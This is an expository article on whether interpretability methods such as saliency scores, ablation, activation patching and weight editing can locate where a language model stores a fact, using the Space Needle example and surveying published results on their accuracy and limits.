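# How Far Saliency, Ablation and Patching Can Show Where a Neural Network Stores a Concept

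## What it means to say a model stores a concept somewhere

In neural network research, localization means finding the part of a trained network responsible for a particular concept, fact or behaviour. The part may be a layer, a neuron, an attention head or a direction in the space of the network's internal values. Most of this work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer what trained networks compute. If engineers knew where a language model stored an outdated fact, they could correct it there without changing anything else. If they knew where it stored instructions for making a pathogen, they could try to remove them, or at least check that a safety measure had acted on the right part.

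Researchers often make localization claims, statements that a concept, fact or behaviour belongs to a named part of a model. The same wording can rest on very different experiments. "The model stores this fact in its middle layers" may mean that someone trained a classifier to detect the fact from those layers' internal values, changed the model's answer by overwriting those values, or changed it by altering the layers' weights. All three findings can hold for the same fact and still locate it in different parts of the model.

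A common example is the fact that the Space Needle, an observation tower, is in Seattle. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) asked where a language model stores such facts. They worked mostly with GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. One of their prompts was "The Space Needle is in downtown", for which the expected next word is "Seattle".

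### Weights, activations and the path to "Seattle"

GPT-2 XL is a transformer, the design behind most current large language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. It starts by looking up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to them:

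new vector = old vector + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP block

The running total at each token position is the residual stream. At each position, an attention head takes a weighted mix of the vectors at that position and all earlier ones, transforms the mix, and adds the result to the stream. The MLP block (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers in between are the activations of the block's neurons. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes each neuron as pairing a "key", the incoming weights that set which pattern turns it on, with a "value", the outgoing weights that set what it then adds to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector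 at the final position into probabilities.

In the sample prompt, the tower's name ends several tokens before the answer must appear. MLP blocks cannot move information between positions, so attention heads have to carry the information that connects the name with Seattle to the prompt's final word. Layers add to the residual stream rather than replace it, so what an early layer writes tends to stay there unless a later layer cancels it.

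The entries of the matrices are weights. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every prompt. The vectors in the stream and the values of the neurons are activations, which the model computes afresh for each prompt. A model saved on disk has no activations, so whatever ties the Space Needle to Seattle must be in the weights. Strictly, then, a claim about storage is a claim about weights, but much of the evidence comes from activations. Saliency scores estimate how much a component matters, usually from gradients. Ablation removes a component's contribution, and activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Meng and colleagues first traced the effects of activations, then changed weights in a second set of experiments with the separate aim of understanding storage.

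### What a localization claim has to specify

A claim that others can test specifies the concept, the inputs, the unit and the comparison. People leave out all four, even the concept, which looks the most obvious. Meng and colleagues write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Space Needle, location, Seattle). An experiment that makes "Seattle" less likely may have disrupted that fact, but it may equally have disrupted the model's representation of the word "Seattle", its ability to identify that the answer should be a city, or its ability to continue English sentences.

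Finding a storage site with one prompt supports a claim about that prompt only, until other prompts have been tested. Meng and colleagues report that a model stores the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle separately from the reversed fact, which starts from Seattle. Their editing method, ROME, rewrites a single fact by changing the weights of one MLP block. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) tested such edits on GPT-2 XL and Meta's LLaMA-2 7B. The edits did well on reliability, meaning that the edited prompt produced the new answer, but much worse when the test reversed the relation or swapped in a synonym. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) question the assumption that a fact sits in a few fixed neurons, since two wordings of one fact can single out different neurons.

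The unit said to store a concept can range from a single neuron to a block of layers, and a claim may combine several kinds of unit. Meng and colleagues hypothesize that factual recall happens in MLP blocks at middle layers, while the model processes the subject's last token. They also conjecture that any one of those middle layers could store a given fact equally well, so their hypothesis does not tie a fact to a particular layer.

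Authors most easily skip the comparison with other sites. Disturbing a third of a network will spoil nearly any answer, so an effect at the claimed site means little until someone has disturbed other sites of the same kind and size. Other facts need checking too, because if the same disturbance also makes the model misplace the Eiffel Tower, the site lacks specificity and may serve landmarks, cities, or factual sentences in general. A complete claim might read: "Over fifty paraphrases, replacing the MLP output of layer 17 at the end of the tower's name lowers the probability of 'Seattle' more than the same replacement at any other layer, and does not change answers about other landmarks." This claim is much easier to prove wrong than "layer 17 stores the fact".

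### Four answers to "where"

The word "where" can refer to four kinds of location. A readable location is one from which an observer can recover the concept, usually with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict, say, a landmark's city from the activations at the end of its name. A used location is one the model's behaviour depends on, so disturbing the activations there stops the model from answering "Seattle" when asked where the Space Needle is. An editable location is one where changing the weights changes the answer, ideally for paraphrases of the question as well and without side effects on other facts. The storage site, which is what people usually mean when they say "stores", is the set of weights that hold what the model learned about the Space Needle in training.

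These locations can be far apart. Suppose training built the link between the Space Needle and Seattle into the MLP weights of layers 5 and 6. When the model processes the end of the name, those layers add a "Seattle" vector to the residual stream. Later layers amplify it, and a probe reads the city most accurately at layer 20. At layer 30, a single attention head copies the city to the last word of the prompt. Ablating that head stops the model from answering correctly, so the strongest used location is layer 30, although the head contains nothing about the Space Needle and would copy "Paris" for the Eiffel Tower just as well. An engineer then gets the model to place the Space Needle in Paris by changing the MLP weights of layer 17 so that they add a "Paris" vector large enough to outweigh "Seattle". Layers 5 and 6 still hold the old fact, so the model could still answer "Seattle" when a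 prompt uses wording that the edit misses.

The gap between readable and used locations, at least, has empirical support. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite Hewitt and Liang's finding that probes can fit randomly assigned labels, and Elazar and colleagues' finding that how easily a probe can extract a property does not correlate with how important the property is to the task.

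The storage site is the hardest of the four locations to define, even in principle. One way to make it precise is to imagine retraining the model on the same text without any mention of the Space Needle, and ask which weights would differ. Nearly all of them probably would, slightly, so the useful question is whether some small set accounts for most of the difference in what the model can output about the tower. Even a fact with a readable, a used and an editable location may have no such set, and therefore no compact storage site.

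### Neurons, directions and superposition

The answer also depends on whether we look at single neurons or at directions across several neurons. Suppose the activations of four neurons each rise by the same amount whenever the city is Seattle. The concept "Seattle" is then the direction (½, ½, ½, ½), written as a vector of length one. If we search neuron by neuron, we find a modest signal in four places, but if we measure along that direction, by adding the four activations and halving the sum, we find the concept in one. Both descriptions are correct. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, explains that the architecture fixes the neurons' axes while training picks the directions that carry concepts, and the two need not match.

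Many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated concepts. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied one cause in small networks trained on artificial data. When the input features were dense (many active at once), a network with two dimensions represented the two most important of five features in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When features were sparse, networks could represent more features than they had dimensions, with some overlap between them, an arrangement called superposition.

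A two-dimensional plane shows how a model can represent more concepts than it has dimensions. Only two perpendicular directions fit in the plane, but three directions fit at 120 degrees to one another, and each can represent a concept. If only the first concept is active, the measurement along its own direction is 1 and the measurement along each of the others is −½. A unit that sets negative values to zero changes the −½ to 0, which correctly indicates that the other concepts are absent. When two concepts are active together, each measures ½ instead of 1, but the loss is small if they seldom occur together.

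A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. If two concepts are represented by perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both concepts, even though there are only as many concepts as neurons. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from superposition and how much from rotated directions.

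Weights raise the same problem. Meng and colleagues treat the second matrix of an MLP block, W, as a memory that links keys to values. A key vector k represents the subject, a value vector v represents what the model should recall about it, and W approximately satisfies Wk = v for many such pairs at once. In the simplest case, where the keys have length one and are at right angles to each other, W is a sum of terms vkᵀ, one for each pair. Each subject's term, including the Space Needle's, adds a small amount to almost every entry of the matrix. No individual weight holds the fact, but the fact is still a single, simple component of the matrix that someone could in principle subtract.

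For reasons like these, researchers have moved from neurons towards learned directions, which Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Knowledge Microscope* are better units for studying factual knowledge. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Zhang and colleagues report that the dictionary is usually 16 to 128 times the model's dimension. However, Joshi and colleagues point out that different dictionaries can satisfy the training objective about equally well, so "the Seattle direction" may depend partly on the tool used to find it.

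### Pearl's ladder and the word "stores"

Researchers usually sort experiments by the kind of question they can answer, using Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) separates three rungs and argues that evidence from a lower rung cannot settle a question on a higher one. Association, P(y | x), is how likely y is given that x was observed. A probe that predicts "Seattle" from activations gives evidence of association. Intervention, P(y | do(x)), is about what happens when an experimenter sets x, as in ablation, patching and weight editing. A counterfactual is about whether y would have followed if x had occurred, when in fact x′ occurred and y′ followed. In Pearl's example, whether aspirin will cure a headache is a question about intervention, while whether the aspirin was what cured it is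 a counterfactual question.

Joshi and colleagues apply the rungs to interpretability and class "stores", "encodes" and "represents" as counterfactual words. In their pilot study, language models rated 186 claims from 50 papers and agreed with one another only moderately. By these ratings, 53.5% of the claims used language that could imply more than the method establishes, or 47% if one excuses phrases that may only be convention. Joshi and colleagues present this as a finding about vocabulary and say it does not discredit the experiments, which seems the right way to take it.

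Joshi and colleagues argue that patching falls short of answering counterfactual questions because it supplies no model of the hidden variables behind a run. This is persuasive for human concepts, which no experimenter can set directly, but less so for activations. Pearl puts counterfactuals beyond ordinary experiments because nobody can re-run a patient's illness without the drug. A researcher can, however, re-run a neural network on the same prompt with one activation changed, which comes close to answering the counterfactual question for that run. Claims about storage stay on the counterfactual rung of Pearl's ladder either way, because testing them would require re-running training.

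### How far a result supports a claim

The rungs sort evidence by kind. The natural measure of its strength is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the localization claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Evidence favours whichever hypothesis makes it more probable, and multiplying the prior odds by the ratio gives the new odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* derives this rule from Bayes' theorem.

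A result that a storage claim predicts can be almost worthless as evidence for it if rival explanations predict the same result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the claim that layer 17's MLP weights store the Space Needle's location starts with a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9. A probe then decodes "Seattle" from the residual stream just after layer 17. This result might have a 95% chance of appearing if the claim is true and an 80% chance if it is false, because anything that layers 5 and 6 wrote into the stream would still be there. The ratio of these chances is about 1.2, which raises the claim's probability from 10% to 12%. A different result, with a 60% chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 3% chance if it is false, has a ratio of 20 and would raise the probability from 10% to 69%, even though the claim gave it a lower chance of appearing than the probe result.

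Some statisticians reject the likelihood ratio as a measure of evidence. The classical school of Fisher, Neyman and Pearson does not accept the law of likelihood, and the likelihoodists, who do, apply it only where each hypothesis fixes exact probabilities. "The claim is false" does not fix them, because it covers a fact in layer 5, a fact spread over thirty layers and many other possibilities, and the ratio's denominator depends on how one weights these. *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022) discusses the philosopher Ian Hacking's worry that a given ratio may not mean the same strength of evidence in different applications, and argues that calibration can repair this. For localization, it is safest to use the ratio to compare results that bear on the same claim, and to treat any single figure as a rough judgement.

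Researchers can estimate the denominator better by running the same test at randomly chosen sites of the same kind and size and counting how often the result is positive where nobody had reason to expect it.

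## What a saliency score measures

Saliency scores take little compute, because one backward pass through a network is enough to score every component in it. A backward pass, which is also used to train networks, starts from one number, usually the output, and works back through the layers to find the gradient, which measures how fast that number would change if each value inside the network changed slightly. Researchers first used gradients to find which pixels had led an image classifier to its label, and later applied the same formulas to neurons, attention heads and weights.

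### Gradients and the choice of baseline

Let F(x) be the output of interest, such as the probability of the label "dog", and let xᵢ be one number in the input, such as the brightness of a pixel. The simplest saliency score is the gradient itself:

gradient = ∂F/∂xᵢ at the actual input

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, describe this as the coefficient of xᵢ in a straight-line approximation to the network around that input. A pixel can have a steep gradient and still contribute little if it is nearly black, so another common score multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value:

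gradient × input = xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ

According to *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), this is a first-order (straight-line) estimate of how much the output would change if the input were zero.

Both scores break down where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. F climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so both scores are 0, even though x is the only input and F would be 0 without it. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

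integrated gradient of xᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. Usually, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximate the integral to within 5%. The scores of all the inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the two outputs, a property called completeness.

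The score therefore depends on the baseline as well as the network. The usual baseline for images is all black, so a black pixel always scores zero, even if it is part of the nose that makes the dog recognisable. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues replace each word with an all-zero vector, which is not a valid input to the network.

The straight-line path from the baseline to the input is also a choice. For F = min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, the smaller input. The Shapley-Shubik method, which switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over the possible orders, gives each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these results somewhat subjective, but they argued that only integrated gradients satisfies certain axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations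 of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that others have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and they offer other sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies. The axioms define what counts as a fair division of credit, and no experiment on the network can show that one division is the true one.

### From pixels to neurons and weights

The x in these formulas can also be an activation inside the network, because we can cut the network at any layer and treat the activations there as inputs to the remaining layers. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai et al., 2022) did this for the MLP neurons of BERT, a Google language model that fills in missing words. F was the probability of the correct missing word, x was a neuron's activation, and the baseline was an activation of zero. The paper called neurons that scored highly across several wordings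 of the same fact "knowledge neurons". Suppressing these neurons made the correct answer less likely and amplifying them made it more likely, although later work disputes how specific they are to a single fact.

Integrated gradients can be applied to neurons inside a network in two ways. If we scale one neuron from zero to its actual value and leave the others alone, the integral equals F with the neuron minus F without it, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, so the score is just the effect of ablating that neuron. If we scale a whole layer together, which takes much less computation, each neuron gets a share of the layer's joint effect, and that share can be large even when ablating the neuron alone would not change F.

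Gradient scores on weights look like more direct evidence of storage, but they add less than one might hope. Take the second matrix of an MLP block, W, which turns the neurons' activations k into the block's output Wk, and let g be the gradient of F with respect to that output. At a single token position, the gradient for the weight Wᵢⱼ is gᵢkⱼ. Multiplying it by the weight estimates the effect of setting the weight to zero. Adding these estimates over all the outgoing weights of neuron j gives

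Σᵢ Wᵢⱼgᵢkⱼ = kⱼ × ∂F/∂kⱼ

The right-hand side is the neuron's activation multiplied by its gradient, so the weight scores only divide up the neuron's existing score. A weight scores highly when its neuron is active and the output is sensitive to what the neuron writes, regardless of what training put in that weight.

Attribution patching applies the same arithmetic to pairs of prompts. Suppose a component has activation a on a prompt about the Space Needle and a′ on the same prompt about the Eiffel Tower. Activation patching would copy a′ into the Space Needle run and measure the change in an output score M, often the log-probability of "Seattle" or its lead over "Paris". Attribution patching estimates that change without making the copy:

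M(a′) − M(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

With a′ = 0, this is gradient × input again, apart from the sign. The estimate is useful because patching needs a separate run for each activation. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) report in *AtP* that Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind language model, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt. Attribution patching uses two forward passes and one backward pass to estimate the effect of patching each one.

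A saliency score's meaning also depends on whether researchers take the gradient in the clean run or the corrupted run. Kramár and colleagues use the clean run, so their score estimates the damage from inserting a corrupted activation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses the corrupted run, so its score estimates how much a clean activation would restore.

### A worked example with two components

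Suppose an output equals min(1, a + b), where a and b are the values of two components. The components could be two attention heads that both copy "Seattle" to the end of the prompt, when one copy is enough for the right answer. On the actual prompt, a = b = 1, so the output is min(1, 2) = 1. In the baseline run, a, b and the output are all 0.

| Question | Calculation for a (b is the same) | Result |
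|---|---|---|
| How fast does the output change near the actual values? | Slope of min(1, a + b) at a = b = 1 | 0 |
| What share of the rise from 0 to 1 does a get along the straight line from the baseline? | Slope is 1 for the first half of the line, then 0 | 0.5 |
| How much output is lost by ablating a alone? | 1 − min(1, 0 + 1) | 0 |
| How much output returns when a alone is copied into the baseline run? | min(1, 1 + 0) − 0 | 1 |

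All the results are correct. The gradient is 0 because a + b is already well above 1, so a small change in either component makes no difference. Integrated gradients give 0.5 because the output rises only while both components climb from 0 to ½, and the two contribute equally to that rise. Each component is sufficient for the full output and neither is necessary, so ablating a gives 0 and copying a into the baseline run gives 1. Someone who ran only the ablation might conclude that a has no effect on the output, and someone who ran only the patch might conclude that the output depends on a alone. These results are harder to interpret in real networks, where other components may change their behaviour to compensate for an ablated one, which is called self-repair.

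Integrated gradients gives the same scores in the opposite case, where both components are necessary and neither is sufficient. Suppose the output is the product ab. Ablating either component then removes the whole output, and copying either one into the baseline run restores nothing. The slope with respect to a along the straight line is α, which averages ½, so each component again scores 0.5.

For min(1, a + b) with a = b = 1, attribution patching happens to get both interventions right. The gradient at the actual values is 0, which matches the effect of ablating a, and the gradient in the baseline run is 1, which matches the effect of restoring it. If b is 0.5 instead, the output is still 1 and the gradient is still 0, so the estimated loss from ablating a is 0, but the real loss is 0.5. Adding the estimates can also give the wrong total. With a = b = 1, ablating both components removes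 the whole output, but the two estimated losses sum to 0.

### How closely the estimates track real patching

Kramár and colleagues identify two reasons why attribution patching misses important components. One is this kind of levelling off, which is common in attention because a head's weights over earlier tokens must sum to 1, and once one of them is close to 1 its slope is nearly zero. The other is cancellation between a component's positive and negative effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a component raises the output by 10 through one route and lowers it by 9 through another, so its true effect is 1. If the approximation overstates the second route by 10%, the estimate is 0.1.

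Their improved method, AtP*, recomputes the attention weights exactly and repeats the backward pass with one layer's gradient blocked at a time, so that effects along different routes no longer cancel. They use all such scores as a filter, then check the highest-scoring components with real patching. This removes false positives but cannot recover a component that scored too low to be checked, so they also patch random subsets of the remaining components to bound what they may have missed.

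Accuracy varies enormously with the model and the kind of component. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), which scored connections between components, found only a weak fit between estimated and real effects (R² = 0.27), with the estimates about twice as large as they should have been. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, compared the two methods in eight models on indirect object identification, a task in which the model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". These are the correlations for half of the models, where 1 would be perfect agreement:

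| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.753 | 0.979 | 0.195 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.740 | 0.461 | 0.006 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.391 | 0.942 | 0.910 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.230 | 0.395 | 0.471 |

Attribution patching was practically useless for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 large, where its scores had a correlation of only 0.006 with those from activation patching. The task involves names in a sentence rather than stored facts, but the result is still awkward for localization because Meng and colleagues placed factual recall in the MLP blocks of a larger GPT-2 model. Jafari and colleagues' method, which changes the rules of the backward pass, raised the correlation to 0.956, but on Qwen2-7B it reached only 0.549 to 0.622.

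In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured attribution patching's error on the five components with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects. The error ran from 7% to 69% across 14 combinations of model and task. They trace the main error to the nonlinear response of the rest of the network to a patch, which the curvature at the patched component itself hardly predicts (r = 0.04). Adding a second-order term for this nonlinearity, in five small steps, cut the error on indirect objects in Llama-3.1-8B from 19.8% to 3.5%.

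Factual recall had some of the worst errors, 42% to 69%, and the correction barely helped, lowering the error on Pythia-410M from 68.7% to 64.4%. Integrated gradients, applied to each attention head separately, left an error of 63.9%. With enough steps, both methods should reproduce the exact effect of the patch. They nearly agree with each other but are still far from the measured effect, so both have probably converged, and most of the remaining error presumably comes from something other than the straight-line approximation. Perhaps what the patch changed doesn't match what the gradient measured. The factual-recall figures are therefore weak evidence about attribution patching itself.

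In the later *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) scored every MLP neuron in three layers of Gemma-2-9B and found far smaller errors, between 1.4% and 1.8% of the total effect. These are hard to compare with the 61% that Zhang and Wang reported for factual recall in the same model, because that figure covers only the five most important components rather than all the neurons in a layer. A small total error can also include large errors in individual scores. In GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of all the error, and anyone trying to identify the responsible component needs those few scores to be right.

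Gradient methods do much better at finding a set of components that work together. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), tests circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and connections that are supposed to perform a task. It keeps each method's highest-scoring connections, replaces the activity on the rest with activity from a contrasting prompt, and measures how far the reduced model departs from the full one, averaged over many circuit sizes. A score of 0 is perfect, and random circuits scored 0.68 to 0.75. Attribution patching on individual connections scored 0.01 to 0.18. It scored worse on whole components, at 0.28 to 0.69, partly because including a component counts as including all its outgoing connections.

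On indirect objects, exact patching did better than attribution patching in GPT-2 (0.02 against 0.03) but worse in Qwen-2.5 (0.49 against 0.15). Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran exact patching on too few examples because it is so slow, and that testing connections one at a time predicts poorly what happens when many change together. The second problem arises with min(1, a + b), where exact ablation scores both components at 0, so a circuit built from those scores could leave out both. The benchmark therefore measures how well a method chooses a set, not how well each score matches the effect of a real patch. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that particularly effective strategies in a follow-up competition included combining several methods and filtering out components whose contributions were unstable.

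### From sensitivity to storage

A saliency score is evidence that an output is sensitive to a value, either near its actual level or on average along a path from a baseline. Concluding from this where the network stores a concept takes several more steps.

Showing that a model uses a component requires changing the component's value and measuring the effect. A saliency score may approximate that effect poorly, and may describe states the model never enters. Integrated gradients, for example, average gradients over activations at 10% or 40% of their normal strength, and real prompts may never produce those combinations.

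As with any localization claim, showing that the component is specific to the fact requires comparing its score with its scores for other landmarks and with the scores of randomly chosen components of the same kind. A score should also depend on what the network learned, but some saliency methods produce similar maps for a trained network and for the same network with randomized weights.

The step from activation to weight is the hardest, because the score doesn't depend on where an activation came from. At layer 17, it depends only on the activation's value, the baseline, and what the later layers do with the activation. Suppose two models are identical from layer 17 onwards and have the same activations there, but one learned the Space Needle's location in layers 5 and 6 and the other in layers 10 and 11. Every saliency score from layer 17 onwards would be the same in both. The layer-30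 attention head that only copies the city would score highly in both models, and so would its weights. We should expect a high score whether a component stores the fact or only passes it along, so the score's likelihood ratio for storage is close to 1. Telling the two models apart would take an experiment on the earlier weights.

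## Randomization tests and what they show about saliency

A trained network and an untrained one of the same design differ only in their weights, so a saliency score that is the same for both cannot depend on anything the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based two tests on this idea and applied them to common methods for scoring image pixels.

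Besides the plain gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, the randomization tests covered several methods that produce clearer pictures. Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero each time the backward pass goes through a ReLU. GradCAM adds up the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, weighting each by its average gradient, to produce a coarse heat map of the image. Guided GradCAM multiplies the two results pixel by pixel.

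### Scrambling the weights and the labels

The parameter test compares a trained network's saliency map with the map for the same network after some or all of its weights are randomized. In the cascading version, Adebayo and colleagues re-initialized the output layer first and worked down towards the input, so that the learned weights disappeared block by block. In the layer-by-layer version, they re-initialized one layer at a time and kept the learned weights in the others. They ran the test on Inception v3, which classifies everyday photographs, and on smaller networks that recognize handwritten digits or items of clothing.

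For the label test, a new network was trained on images with shuffled labels until it was more than 95% accurate on that training set. A network can do this only by memorizing the labels, and on new images these networks did no better than chance. If a method gives the same map for such a network as for one that learned the true labels, the map cannot explain how images relate to labels.

They measured similarity between maps in four ways: the rank correlation of the pixel scores, the rank correlation of their absolute values, an index of local visual structure called SSIM, and the correlation between summaries of the edges in each map. To calibrate the measures, they compared real maps with random noise, and every measure was within 0.005 of zero.

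The gradient and GradCAM passed the parameter test because their maps changed as the learned weights were replaced with random ones. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. One network estimated children's ages from X-rays of their bones. Its Guided Backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map for a network with completely random weights, so a doctor could not have used it to learn which bones affected the trained model's estimates.

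Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave a mixed result. The shape of a bird was still visible after several blocks of Inception v3 had become random, and the absolute rank correlation, SSIM and the edge measure all reflected the resemblance. But the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. In the label test, too, many scores changed sign but the digit remained easy to see. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit when the network had learned random labels.

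### Why a map can look right without the network

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness in an image. It uses no network and no training data, yet Adebayo and colleagues found its output very similar to some saliency maps, especially those from Guided Backpropagation. Because objects have outlines, an edge detector also tends to mark the object that the classifier named. A viewer who wants to know why a network classified an image as "bird" may therefore see the bird's outline in a saliency map and accept it as the reason.

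"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" explains why saliency maps resemble the output of an edge detector, using a very small network that slides one 3×3 filter over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. A pixel's saliency score is its gradient, which depends on the filter's weights and on which of the nine nearby results are above zero. In an even patch of sky, the same results are above zero everywhere, so every pixel gets the same score. At an edge, the pattern changes and so does the score. The map therefore outlines edges even when the filter's weights are random.

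Integrated gradients maps can still look like the input after the network is randomized because the method multiplies each pixel's averaged gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, and that difference does not depend on the weights. With a black baseline, bright pixels therefore tend to get scores with large absolute values. Randomizing the network can flip a bright pixel's score from positive to negative, which moves the pixel from the top of the signed ranking to the bottom while the absolute value stays large.

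Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, checked this by leaving out the multiplier. Inception's maps then looked random from the third layer of the cascade onwards, and SSIM was about half what it was with the multiplier. They also tested BERT on judging whether film reviews were positive. Its scores changed under randomization both with and without the multiplier, and their typical similarity to the original scores was close to zero. A word's score is a sum over the many numbers in its input vector, so positive and negative terms largely cancel, and the vector has no visible outline to preserve. Results for photographs therefore do not necessarily apply to language models.

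### Objections to the tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task confounds the parameter test. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object, so a correct map for the trained network should highlight it. A random network that preserves the image well may give a map that highlights it too. The two maps would then agree even if the saliency method were sensitive to the weights.

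One study used tasks designed so that the correct map for a trained network would differ from a random network's map. In one task, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant photograph for the trained network and both photographs for the random one. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed the randomization test on these tasks.

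This is a good reason not to call Guided Backpropagation independent of the model in general. But when a trained and a random network give the same map of a digit, the map is still no evidence of what the trained network learned, whether the fault lies with the method or the task. Yona and Greenfeld accept the principle behind the tests but worry that the tests may be too easy to pass.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) objected to ranking methods by how much their maps change under randomization. They proved that a map of random noise gets close to the best possible SSIM result, because noise is uncorrelated with any earlier map. Gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise, which helps them pass the test. When they instead blurred the highest-scoring patches of an image and measured the effect on the classifier, Guided Backpropagation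 did substantially better than the gradient and integrated gradients.

Randomizing from the top also leaves much of a network intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake, nothing above them can respond to it, so an accurate map should give the lake a low score both before and after randomization. Large activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a random layer receives two equally numerous groups of activations, one ten times as large as the other. By the paper's theorem, when the large group's contribution is positive, the small group's contribution is at least as large in only about 3% of random draws. Skip connections also preserve information by carrying values past a layer unchanged. In ResNet-34, an image classifier with such connections, the outputs before and after randomizing one layer were clearly correlated. A transformer's residual stream is also a chain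 of skip connections, so randomizing one of its layers should be a mild test.

Binder and colleagues conclude that the parameter test should be used only as a binary check of whether randomization changes the map at all. Even so, failing the test rules out a score as evidence for any claim about learned content in that setting, because a score that is equally likely for a trained and an untrained network has a likelihood ratio of 1.

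Passing these tests establishes much less. A program could use a network's weights to seed a random-number generator and print the numbers as a saliency map. Randomizing the weights or the labels would change the map completely, but the map would still be useless. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats the checks as necessary but not sufficient. A score can also depend on the weights without identifying which weights store a fact. The attention head that only copies "Seattle" learned to copy during training, so its score could pass both tests.

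### What complete and linear scores cannot settle

People often use saliency scores to predict what would happen if a feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that scores from methods that are both complete and linear give no general basis for such predictions. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, which here may be a set of inputs whose outputs are averaged. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

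The theorem is about how the output behaves when one feature moves by up to some distance δ from its actual value. It has two main conditions:

- The feature can vary continuously over that range, and the baseline lies at least partly outside it.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the local behaviour in question with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size usually meet this condition.

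Now suppose someone has to choose between two hypotheses about the local behaviour, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls", and sees only the scores. Let the true negative rate be the lowest probability, over all models where the first hypothesis holds, that the person accepts it. Let the true positive rate be the lowest probability, over all models where the second holds, that the person rejects the first. Then, for any rule the person could follow,

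true negative rate ≤ 1 − true positive rate

Tossing a coin reaches this limit, since it gives ½ for both rates, so no rule that uses only the scores is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

A model with one feature shows why. Suppose the baseline is 0, the actual input is 1 and δ is 0.2, and the model outputs 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Completeness then fixes the feature's score at 1, but for inputs between 0.8 and 1.2 the output could stay flat, rise from 0.8 to 1.2, or fall from 1.2 to 0.8. The proof generalises this by showing that, for any local behaviour and any number, some model has that behaviour and a feature score equal to that number.

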